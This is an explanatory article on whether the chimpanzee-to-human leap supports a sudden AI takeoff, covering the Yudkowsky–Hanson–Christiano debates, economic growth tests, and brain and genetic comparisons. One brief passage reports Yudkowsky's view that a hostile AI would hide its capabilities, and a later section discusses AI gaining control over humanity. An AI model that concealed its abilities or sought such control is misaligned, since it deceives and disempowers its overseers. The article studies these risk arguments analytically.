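# The chimpanzee-to-human leap as an argument for discontinuous AI takeoff

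## AI takeoff and the human lineage: what is being compared

In the debate about how suddenly artificial intelligence will become powerful, some writers on AI risk compare AI progress to the chimpanzee-to-human leap. Humans and chimpanzees descend from the same population of African apes and still have similar brains, yet only humans learned to farm, build cities and fly to the Moon. These writers infer that a modest improvement to an AI system could also bring an enormous gain in power, with few intermediate stages. Their critics answer that evolution never selected apes for technology or science, whereas AI companies constantly select their systems for usefulness.

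Four people come up repeatedly in this debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has used the comparison since 2008 as evidence for a sudden jump. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky that year and expected a gradual transition, like the coming of farming or industry. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, argued for the gradual side in a 2018 essay. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post that retells their dispute. Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, included how to treat the analogy from human evolution in a list of topics for safety research, and debated AI risk with Yudkowsky in 2021.

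### Speed and discontinuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) repeats his categories, in which slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones last months or years, and fast ones last minutes to days. Usage has since changed. In Cotra's *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within a matter of years in a "slow" takeoff, which Bostrom would have called moderate. In the fast version, AI gets far beyond human ability within months of automating its own research, and centuries' worth of new technology then follows in months or even days.

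Continuity is a separate question from speed, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating them. A takeoff is continuous if each system is only somewhat more capable than the one before. It is discontinuous if capability or impact jumps well above its earlier trend, with no intermediate systems of comparable impact. A continuous takeoff can still be very fast. Another Astral Codex Ten post, on a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares this to Mount Everest, where every point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. Davidson's model is continuous, yet AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

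Someone can also accept that a technology improves smoothly and still expect its effects on the world to arrive all at once. Suppose, as Astral Codex Ten does, that an AI's effective IQ triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 produces a minor paper about a benchmark, while a rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the rate of improvement is the same. Yudkowsky makes a related point about the first nuclear reactor in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published log of their online argument. An hour before the Chicago pile went critical, it was almost critical, but earlier nuclear systems had yielded little net power.

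People care about the difference mainly because it affects how much warning they would get. If takeoff is gradual, researchers can test systems that fall slightly short of human ability, governments have time to notice that something is wrong, and many companies and countries would influence the outcome. If takeoff is sudden, safety work has to be ready before anyone can test it on the systems it is meant for, and whoever builds the first such system may gain an overwhelming lead.

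### Christiano's doubling test

To make this checkable, Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.) The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. If the two could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow unless output had been shrinking, because any one-year doubling would sit inside a four-year period over which output also at least doubled.

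World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is 2.8% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So "slow" is a poor name for a takeoff that includes several years in which the world economy grows at nearly seven times its present pace.

AI Impacts ran the same comparison over estimates of world output going back thousands of years, looking for any doubling that was not preceded by one taking at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the start of farming, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The older case is uncertain because estimates for such distant times are sparse. Perhaps more surprisingly, the Industrial Revolution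 isn't on the list, so by this measure it was a slow takeoff.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a weakness in the test, which is that the economy could fail it even if AI improves smoothly. Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for 0.5 units of output and everything else for 100, and that the AI part grows fivefold every year while the rest grows 3%. Total output goes from 100.5 to about 106, 119, 172 and then 425. It more than doubles in the fourth year, with no four-year doubling before that. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but it is too small to have much effect on the total until near the end.

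Yudkowsky expects the test to fail because, as he predicts in the 2021 log, growth will stay around 5% a year until the world abruptly ends. If an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as output doubling within a year, he is willing to predict that no four-year doubling will come first. He thinks regulators may keep useful but imperfect systems off the market, and that an AI with hostile aims would have reason to hide what it can do. In either case, output figures would show little sign of AI's capabilities beforehand. The test is still useful, because Christiano and Yudkowsky make opposite predictions about it, but a failed test wouldn't by itself show that AI capability had jumped.

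### Why both sides expect more than economists do

Most economists expect neither of these things. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, included 69 leading economists. The typical economist forecast US growth of about 2.5% a year. For a scenario in which AI by 2030 outperforms all humans at many tasks and runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, the median forecast for growth in 2050 was still only 3.5%, with an 80% range reaching up to 7%. Growth of 7% a year would double the economy in about ten years, much longer than four, though these forecasts are for US rather than world growth.

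In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way but call economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their reasons are mostly about the rest of the economy. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use, power plants take years to build, and some work will still need people. They think 4–5% a year is a more reasonable baseline, which alone would make a country about twice as rich in 15 years. They add that standard growth theory doesn't rule out explosive growth, but that it would require many things to go right together, including fast automation across the whole economy and buyers for all the extra output.

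Yudkowsky and Christiano both put much more weight on a feedback loop in which AI that can do research can help build better AI, which does research faster still. Yudkowsky thinks the loop could close suddenly. Christiano thinks AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration should start earlier and build up, but he also expects runaway growth eventually. Cotra describes the "slow" view similarly, except that the loop also has to include factories, chips and the other physical parts of making AI, so it takes longer to get going. According to Cotra, many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

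Christiano is still worried about the near future. In a November 2026 interview, he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Economists have not adopted such views. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may lie more in their starting assumptions than in their beliefs about AI. The argument from chimpanzees is mostly debated among technologists.

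### The human lineage in outline

The biological half of the comparison covers about seven million years. A hominin is any member of the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage (older texts in this debate use "hominid"). The dates below are approximate, and new fossils regularly change them.

| Stage | Approximate date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Split from the chimpanzee lineage | 6–7 million years ago | An African ape population divided |
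| *Australopithecus* | 4.2–2 million years ago | Hominins that walked upright and had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million–100,000 years ago | Larger-brained toolmakers who spread from Africa across much of Asia |
| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 years ago | Close relatives of modern humans in Europe and western Asia |
| *Homo sapiens* | From 300,000 years ago | Our own species |
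| Farming | From about 11,000 years ago | People began to live from crops and herds |
| Industry | From about 250 years ago | Machines and fossil fuels took over much of production |

The entries in the table do not form a single line of descent, because Neanderthals were a separate branch that lived at the same time as *Homo sapiens* and interbred with it. The table also leaves out many other hominins. The last two entries differ from the rest because no new species appeared when farming or industry began. People were doing new things with brains that their ancestors already had. One of the main points in dispute is how much of the human leap came from the brain and how much from accumulated knowledge.

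Chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors. The last common ancestor was an ape population that was neither human nor chimpanzee, and the chimpanzee lineage has been evolving for as long as ours since the split. It later divided into chimpanzees and bonobos, which are equally close to us. The "chimp to human transition" that writers in the AI debate often mention never took place. They use the living chimpanzee as a stand-in for the common ancestor because nobody can test the abilities of an extinct ape, and no fossil is generally accepted as that ancestor. The substitution is reasonable for some purposes, but any difference between humans and chimpanzees today could come from change in either lineage, and comparing the two species doesn't directly show how those changes unfolded.

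### Natural selection and gradient descent

The comparison involves two processes of gradual improvement. Natural selection produced the human brain, and gradient descent produces most of what a modern AI system can do.

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring survive. Gene variants that leave more copies of themselves become common. Biologists call this reproductive success fitness, and it has no necessary link to strength or cleverness. A dull animal that raises four young is fitter than a bright one that raises two. Even a small advantage can make a variant common. If a variant starts out in one animal in a thousand and leaves 1% more copies per generation than its rivals, it takes about 700 generations to reach half the population, or some 17,000 years for an ape with a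 25-year generation. Selection doesn't favor a mutation because it might let distant descendants do chemistry. The mutation spreads only if it helps its carriers reproduce now, or by luck.

Gradient descent trains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers choose a measure of error, the loss. In a language model's first stage of training, the loss reflects how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. A computer works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss, then moves every parameter a small step that way. The new parameters are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the old parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the step size. In a toy model with one parameter, now at 2, the loss might be the parameter's squared distance from its best value, 3. The slope at 2 is −2, so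 with a step size of 0.1 the parameter moves to 2.2, then to 2.36, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64 to 0.41. Training a large model repeats such steps over enormous amounts of data.

Natural selection and AI training both make small changes and keep what scores better, and neither requires anyone to understand the resulting mind. The selection target, meaning the trait or score that the process actually rewards, matters in both. Natural selection rewards reproductive fitness, which nobody chose, whereas AI developers choose the target and can change it when the results disappoint them. Developers also run a slower selection process by trying different designs and training methods and keeping the ones that work.

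The parallel is loose in other ways. Genes mostly specify how to grow a brain, which then learns over a lifetime, while gradient descent writes what a network learns directly into its parameters. Some people therefore think that training resembles an animal's learning more than it resembles evolution. In the 2021 log, Yudkowsky stresses that natural selection adds relatively few genes at a time, whereas gradient descent can absorb patterns from far more data than any animal encounters, though he considers those patterns shallower.

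## The argument from chimpanzees to AI, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument from chimpanzees to AI goes like this:

1. The biological difference between humans and chimpanzees is small.
2. The difference in power between them is enormous, and it arose quickly.
3. So the space of possible minds contains places where a small change in design yields a very large gain in ability.
4. AI development may cross such a place.
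5. So AI capability could jump.

Biologists and archaeologists can check the claims about apes, but nobody can directly check the inference from those claims to "the space of possible minds", which covers minds of every kind. Applying the inference to AI also assumes that engineers will come across the same sort of place in that space as evolution did.

### What each premise contributes

The small biological difference between chimpanzees and humans matters because it rules out a specialized organ as the explanation for human power. If humans had evolved a separate organ for engineering over millions of years, it would explain our power just as echolocation explains how bats catch moths in the dark, and we would learn nothing about thresholds. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deny that humans have such an organ in *Will AI cross critical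 thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but Yudkowsky and Soares see size as the main difference in gross anatomy, with human brains three or four times larger.

The argument requires a large gap in power, and few people dispute that there is one. The claim that it opened quickly is more contentious. If the gap opened slowly, it could be the sum of many modest gains, with moderately powerful species along the way, which is what a continuous takeoff would look like. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) conceded that enough time had passed since humans and chimpanzees split for much complex adaptation, so the gap might reflect a cascade of changes. He countered with the similar anatomy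 of the two brains and the sudden improvement in human artefacts a few tens of thousands of years ago.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects that the leap did not come shortly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If most of the gain in power came long after most of the change in brains, the small change may explain little of the large gain, which would weaken the argument.

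The inference about possible minds generalizes from one species. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 forum post, explains it by picturing every possible design as a point on a landscape, where height represents performance. Evolution can only take short steps because offspring differ little from their parents. If performance still changed abruptly, the path must have crossed a cliff. The post treats this as weak evidence that AI developers will meet cliffs too, since a steep place on one path doesn't show that other paths are steep.

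The inference also assumes that the gain came from a better mind. In 2008 Yudkowsky considered the possibility that our ancestors instead became more curious and applied the brainpower they already had in new directions. In that case, he wrote, he wouldn't expect the same discontinuity in AI, and would expect AI to be more effective at earlier stages than our evolutionary history suggests.

The argument applies to AI only with the premise that AI may also cross a point where capability jumps. Yudkowsky allowed that the whole comparison might not apply to AIs built by programmers. Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that AI *could* jump. Forecasting a jump would also require knowing how common such points are and how close current systems are to one.

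### Size, speed and scale

People often run together three versions of the argument that need different evidence and support different conclusions.

In the size version, set out above, a small change has a large effect, regardless of how many years either took. Its sharpest form adds a contrast with monkeys. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling, the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The step to chimpanzees was "pretty boring", while the step to humans led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. If the same proportional increase can have such different results, a long run of uneventful increases doesn't guarantee that the next one will be uneventful.

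Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave the speed version of the argument in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). Evolution needed about 50 million years, and major redesigns of several brain structures, to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees. It then needed only about five million years and very minor changes to get from chimpanzees to humans. Alexander concludes that our everyday sense of the distances between minds is wrong, and illustrates this with two made-up IQ scales.

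| Mind | Everyday scale | Evolutionary scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 30 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 60 |
| "Village idiot" | 60 | 90 |
| Average human | 100 | 98 |
| Einstein | 200 | 100 |

If AI gains two points a year, then on the everyday scale it takes 35 years to get from chimpanzee to average human and another 50 to reach Einstein. On the evolutionary scale, the same steps take 19 years and one year. Five years after reaching Einstein's level, AI is as far above him as he is above the village idiot.

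But the AI in this example improves steadily, by the same two points every year, and Alexander uses the example to argue for what he calls a moderate takeoff. His case for a faster one relies on extra computing power and on AI improving itself. So the speed version supports a rapid continuous takeoff at least as well as a discontinuous one. It also assumes that the time evolution took to produce something is a good guide to how hard it is for engineers to build. Alexander later converted evolutionary time into AI research time by matching 500 million years of animal evolution to the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years since the chimpanzee split correspond to about one year of AI research. He called the comparison forced, which seems right.

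The scale version comes from a drawing that Yudkowsky used in lectures and described in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). It shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein bunched near the left end of a line that extends far beyond them to the right. Nick Bostrom drew a similar one in *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky argued that the two humans have the same brain parts, with perhaps a few minor genetic tweaks between them, and that the chimpanzee is much further from either human than they are from each other. If AI moves along this line at a roughly steady pace, very little time will separate an AI that matches an ordinary person from one that surpasses every scientist.

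Cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far to the right. They may have had different quantities in mind. Yudkowsky was measuring distance in the space of brain designs, on a line with no units. A plot of contributions to physics would put most humans next to the chimpanzee. Neither plot shows how many months of engineering separate two points. A reader quoted in *Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model*, a later discussion of the post, doubted even the order of the points, arguing that the most severely disabled humans and the most able apes probably overlap.

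The size and scale versions also make different assumptions about the gap between human and chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky needs the gap to be small when he argues that a small change can have a large effect, and large when he argues that AI will pass quickly through the human range. Both can be true, because the gap could be small compared with the whole range of animal brains and still large compared with the differences among people. But a writer who moves from one version to the other has changed what the gap is being compared with.

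### The 2008 exchange over brains

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance above 10%.

In Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two imaginary observers, Believer and Skeptic, argue about some hominids that have started to talk. They have seen everything in the universe so far except intelligence. Believer thinks brains will soon design complex machines in centuries, while evolution takes hundreds of thousands of years. Skeptic replies that animals have had brains for a very long time without building such machines, and that a handaxe is crude compared with a dividing cell.

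Skeptic then asks why only the hominids should take off. Chimpanzees share 95% of the hominid genome, and most of the evolution that shaped hominid brains also shaped chimpanzee brains, so if hominids are good at trading ideas, chimpanzees should be 95% as good. Believer answers that there might be "discontinuous returns on brain complexity", but can only guess why. The benefits of learning during childhood might compound. A slightly better capacity for abstraction might make the search for ideas much faster, or a brain might become powerful enough to control itself. Chimpanzees might lack a single necessary component. Hominids might have reached a point, which chimpanzees haven't, where small genetic changes bring large gains. Or all of these might be true and multiply one another's effects.

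Skeptic's rule that 95% of the design gives 95% of the performance fails badly for humans, the one case the dialogue covers, but that doesn't mean it will fail for AI too. When a reader asked how this was anything more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky replied that it wasn't, adding, "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He wanted readers to see how absurd the truth about humans would have sounded beforehand, so that they wouldn't dismiss predictions about AI just for sounding absurd.

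Hanson replied in the comments that once early humans had stumbled on some key improvement to the brain, chimpanzees had no way to get it, because genes rarely cross between species. The improvement could spread only as humans spread. Among people, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which limits how far ahead the first group to have one can get. On this view, the present gap between humans and chimpanzees reflects both the value of the improvement and chimpanzees' inability to copy it. Hanson asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading to other AIs.

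Yudkowsky thought Hanson was treating a better brain as if it were a better tool, like the computer mouse. A person can use a mouse that someone else invented, but can't install an improved cortex. This difference explains why humans might fall behind AI, but it answers Hanson's question less well, since one AI may well be able to adopt another's improvements.

About a week later, in *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky wrote that the human case "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. He added that it couldn't literally be a missing gear, because every ancestor along the way had to have a working brain. His favoured candidate was some form of reflection, in which the brain models or controls itself. But he put far more weight on AI rewriting its own algorithms. The chimpanzee comparison was there to show that a discontinuity had happened once without any such feedback. (His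 2013 report, announced in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, draws a different argument from the growth of hominid brains, about the rising fitness returns on brain size.)

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2008), Hanson treated human origins as one of several occasions when growth switched to a much faster rate. Over roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the population rose from about 10,000 protohumans to about four million people, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farmers then doubled their numbers about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. After the Industrial Revolution, world output came to double about every 15 years, another 60-fold speedup. Hanson more tentatively added an earlier era in which animal brains grew, ending when the first protohumans appeared.

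If AI causes another such shift, he expects the world economy to double every week to every month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months.) If the change is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution was, relative to the growth rates before and after it, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend. Although this is a gradualist forecast, it might fail Christiano's doubling test.

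The disagreement was mostly about who gains. Hanson noted that humans displaced chimpanzees, farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming, but that the gains became less unequal over time. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas farming and industry spread to many peoples. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily. A faster growth mode could therefore arrive abruptly without any one project taking over the world.

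Yudkowsky thought the list was wrong, and that including farming set too low a standard. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) he doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought, especially before writing. Farming interested him because it led to regular trade, then to records of debt, and so to writing. He also distrusted extrapolating a trend once its underlying causes had changed. Human brains produced all the growth since the first humans, so in his view the growth curve is a poor guide to what happens once something else does the thinking. Hanson himself thought there was a 25% to 50% chance that his series would not continue roughly as before.

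Hanson's series is short, with only two shifts that anyone can measure even roughly, but Yudkowsky infers his threshold from one. The objection that the causes have changed also applies to the chimpanzee comparison, since natural selection produced chimpanzee and human minds, while paid engineers produce AI.

### The comparison in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares titled the first chapter of their book "Humanity's Special Power", according to the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 1*. Elsewhere in the supplement, they say AI will "probably" cross critical thresholds.

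They explain thresholds with nuclear fission. A chain reaction grows or dies out depending on how many further neutrons each neutron produces on average. If that number is 0.99, almost no neutrons remain after a thousand rounds. If it is 1.01, there are about 21,000 times as many neutrons as at the start. Adding a little uranium can raise the number from 0.99 to 1.01, even though the neutrons themselves are no different.

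This changes the argument from its 2008 form. Yudkowsky and Soares now stress that our ancestors' brains grew and improved in small steps, so gradual change in fossil skulls doesn't count against their argument. It requires only that the results of those changes were abrupt. The intermediate hominins are therefore very important, since the case for a threshold is strongest if *Homo erectus*, with a brain well on the way to ours, had little of our power.

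They don't claim to know what the threshold was. It might have been communication, a grasp of abstract concepts, something nobody has thought of, or a mixture of things that each had to be good enough. They admit that language and science may not work as thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. They suggest that better long-term memory, or AI that can build smarter AI, might be a threshold instead.

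*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also points out that AI systems grow faster than brains did. It gives 1.5 billion parameters for GPT-2 and an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, about a thousandfold increase in four years. That is equivalent to five successive fourfold increases, each at least as large in proportion as the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and ours. GPT-4 did not gain control of the planet, so a size increase like the one from chimpanzees to humans clearly isn't enough by itself. The supplement allows that another three- or fourfold increase might be enough, or that AI might need a new architecture and a decade of research.

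### Losing control without a jump

Chimpanzees also appear in a separate argument about who ends up in charge. Humans are smarter than chimpanzees and control what happens to them, so an AI much smarter than us might control what happens to us. Alexander makes the same point with lions, which are bigger, stronger and faster than people but live in our zoos. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) identifies loss of control as the central claim of the 2025 book, too.

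This argument doesn't need a discontinuity, only that AI eventually becomes much more capable than people, whether that takes a weekend or a century. Yudkowsky and Soares think a very fast takeoff is decently likely, but they say their case doesn't depend on it. In their view, thresholds change how early people have to act. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* similarly distinguished arguing that greatly superhuman AI is physically possible from arguing that it will arrive before anyone notices that AI is nearly human.

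Testing the control argument also requires different evidence. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* grants that humans dominate chimpanzees but objects that this is a sample size of one, and adds that leopards eat chimpanzees even though chimpanzees are presumably cleverer. Vinding doubts the comparison because chimpanzees can barely begin to understand human science or politics, while humans can use physics, computer science and evolutionary theory to reason about any future intelligence. Neither objection has much to do with whether AI capability will jump. The relevant evidence for that question is what changed in the human brain, when it changed, and what our ancestors could do at each stage.

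## How different human and chimpanzee brains are

The argument from chimpanzees starts from the claim that only a small biological change separates them from us, which is true by some measures and not by others. A human brain is several times the size of a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts in much the same arrangement. The two species' DNA is nearly identical by one common count and noticeably different by others.

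### Brain size and neuron counts

An adult human brain averages about 1,350 cubic centimetres and an adult chimpanzee's about 390, a ratio of roughly three and a half. People who say "three times" or "four times" are mostly rounding this ratio down or up. The ratio also depends slightly on which apes are compared. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* puts the human brain at three times the size of great ape brains in general, which include those of gorillas, whose brains are somewhat bigger than chimpanzees'.

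The human-to-chimpanzee ratios are lower for counts of neurons, the cells that do most of the brain's signalling. The gap is smallest in the cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language.

| Measure | Apes | Humans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | About 390 cm³ (chimpanzee) | About 1,350 cm³ | 3.5 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | About 29 billion (gorilla, orangutan) | 86 billion | 3 |
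| Neurons in the cortex | 6–7 billion (chimpanzee) | 16 billion | 2.3–2.7 |

The cortical figures are from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, as quoted in UPI (2016). The whole-brain ratio is from *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, and it is probably slightly above three for chimpanzees. None of these figures is very exact. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others. A ratio between species means little unless both counts used the same method.

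These counts change Astral Codex Ten's contrast with monkeys, in which both steps were roughly fourfold. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* puts the macaque at about 6.4 billion neurons, which makes the step from macaque to great ape about 4.5-fold and the step from great ape to human only about threefold. The contrast is slightly sharper than in the original, because the step that led to spaceships was proportionally smaller. In absolute terms that step was much larger, adding some 57 billion neurons compared with 23 billion. The argument works only if proportions are the right measure, and nothing in the biology settles whether they are.

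### A scaled-up primate brain

Neuroscientists used to describe the human brain as an outlier. It is about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of our weight, and the usual account was that it had an overdeveloped cortex, 100 billion neurons and ten times as many supporting cells. Herculano-Houzel doubted these numbers and helped develop a new way to count brain cells. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interviewed her about the method in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014). Researchers turn preserved brain tissue into a soup of free-floating cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, count them in small samples and scale up the counts to estimate the total. They therefore don't have to guess how densely neurons are packed in each part of the brain.

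Researchers counted 86 billion neurons in the human brain and about as many other cells. Herculano-Houzel (2009) concluded in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that it is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain", and told UPI that it "is remarkable, but it is not exceptional." The rules that relate mass to neuron number in other primates predict that a primate brain with 86 billion neurons would be roughly the size of ours. The human cortex holds 19% of the brain's neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in the rest of the human brain is what one would expect for a primate, and is not the highest among primates.

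Volume alone is a poor guide to ability across distant species. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, which left only about 6 billion for everything else. The claim that human brains are simply bigger holds up against this comparison only if it means that humans have more cortical neurons than other primates.

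The scaling result means only that our brain has a normal design *for its size*. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, points out that the size itself is abnormal, because brain and body size usually go together and humans have small bodies for such large brains. Something in human development uncoupled the two.

Anatomists also disagree about the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning and self-control. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the region contains about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Older measurements, repeated in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, found that it makes up nearly 30% of the cortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. These results don't directly contradict each other, because one is a share of neurons, the other is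 a share of cortex, and researchers draw the region's border in different places. But the neuron numbers don't support the claim that the prefrontal cortex is what sets humans apart.

### Wiring and slow development

If evolution had added a new kind of part, one might expect to find it under a microscope. So far nobody clearly has. Lancaster reports that other primates have the areas that humans use for language, that the layers of the cortex are the same in humans and other apes, and that several supposedly human-only neuron types later turned up in other mammals. (One candidate, the rosehip neuron, is still open, because researchers have compared it only with mice.)

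Human neurons branch more than chimpanzee neurons, and their dendrites, the branches that receive signals, are longer in every cortical area that researchers have compared. Lancaster estimates that the human cortex has gained roughly 14 trillion connections, including those from its extra neurons. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links regions important for language, reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees. There are also signs of rearrangement at the front of the brain. *The prefrontal cortex* describes working memory, the ability to hold something in mind while using it, as occupying most of the side of the prefrontal cortex in rhesus monkeys but only the rear part of it in humans, which leaves room for more abstract functions further forward.

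It is hard to say how much of this counts as a new design. When a brain's neuron count triples, each neuron can't stay connected to the same fraction of the others, because the wiring would take up too much space. So some rewiring comes with growth, whether or not natural selection favoured it for its own sake.

Researchers can't study chimpanzee fetuses for ethical reasons, so they compare brain development using organoids, small clusters of developing brain tissue grown from stem cells. According to Lancaster, the earliest stem cells in human organoids take longer than those in chimpanzee or gorilla organoids to switch to the type that produces neurons. They keep multiplying during the delay, so more of them are available when neuron production starts, and the resulting cortex is wider but has the same layers.

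Human brains also take longer to mature after birth. A human newborn's brain is under a third of its adult size, compared with about 40% in chimpanzees, and its nerve fibres keep gaining insulation well into adulthood. This slower development might matter as much as brain size, since it exposes a growing brain to years of other people's knowledge. It isn't clearly a case of either "more neurons" or "a new module".

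### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Some genes are unique to humans, and two of them have attracted particular interest because they act in the developing cortex.

The gene ARHGAP11B arose about five million years ago, when a copying error duplicated part of an older gene. According to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*, a later mutation changed how cells splice the gene's RNA, which gave the protein a new ending. The new protein increases the number of basal progenitors, cells that divide to make cortical neurons.

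Biologists have put the gene ARHGAP11B into several animals that lack it. According to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*, it produced more basal progenitors in mouse embryos and, in half the cases, made the normally smooth cortex fold. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* that ferrets with the gene made neurons for longer and ended up with more of them in the upper layers of the cortex. Marmoset fetuses given the gene under its own human control sequence grew a larger and more folded cortex. The most direct comparison, in *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, used chimpanzee and human organoids. Adding the gene to the chimpanzee organoids doubled their basal progenitors, and blocking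 its protein in the human organoids cut the number to the chimpanzee level.

The NOTCH2NL genes came from a similar accident. Humans have three working copies. Several other primates carry related sequences, but only the developing human brain appears to make the protein, according to *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*. The protein keeps stem cells dividing and delays them from becoming neurons. When researchers raised its level in mice or in human cells, the stem cells multiplied, and when they knocked out two of the genes in human organoids, the cells became neurons too early. Among people who lack the stretch of chromosome 1 that contains these genes, 72% have an abnormally small head, and among those with an extra copy, 42% have an abnormally large one. That stretch also contains other genes, so NOTCH2NL may not account for the whole effect.

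These new genes mostly produce more of the cells that other apes already have, which fits the idea of a scaled-up brain, rather than a reorganized one, quite well. The ferret result is a partial exception, because upper-layer neurons mainly connect parts of the cortex with one another, so adding them changes the balance of the wiring as well as the total. All of these experiments measured cells and tissue, so they don't show how much cleverer an ape would be with the gene.

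### What "99% the same" leaves out

DNA is a long sequence built from four chemical letters, or bases, and the human genome is about three billion letters long. The famous 99% similarity between human and chimpanzee DNA comes from lining up matching stretches of the two genomes and counting the places where a single letter differs. There are about 35 million, a little over 1% of the total.

That count omits stretches of DNA that only one species has, or that sit in a different place in each. Lancaster puts these at more than 90 million bases, which brings the difference to about 4%. The count also omits any DNA that researchers couldn't read, and until recently they couldn't reliably read the most repetitive parts of ape genomes.

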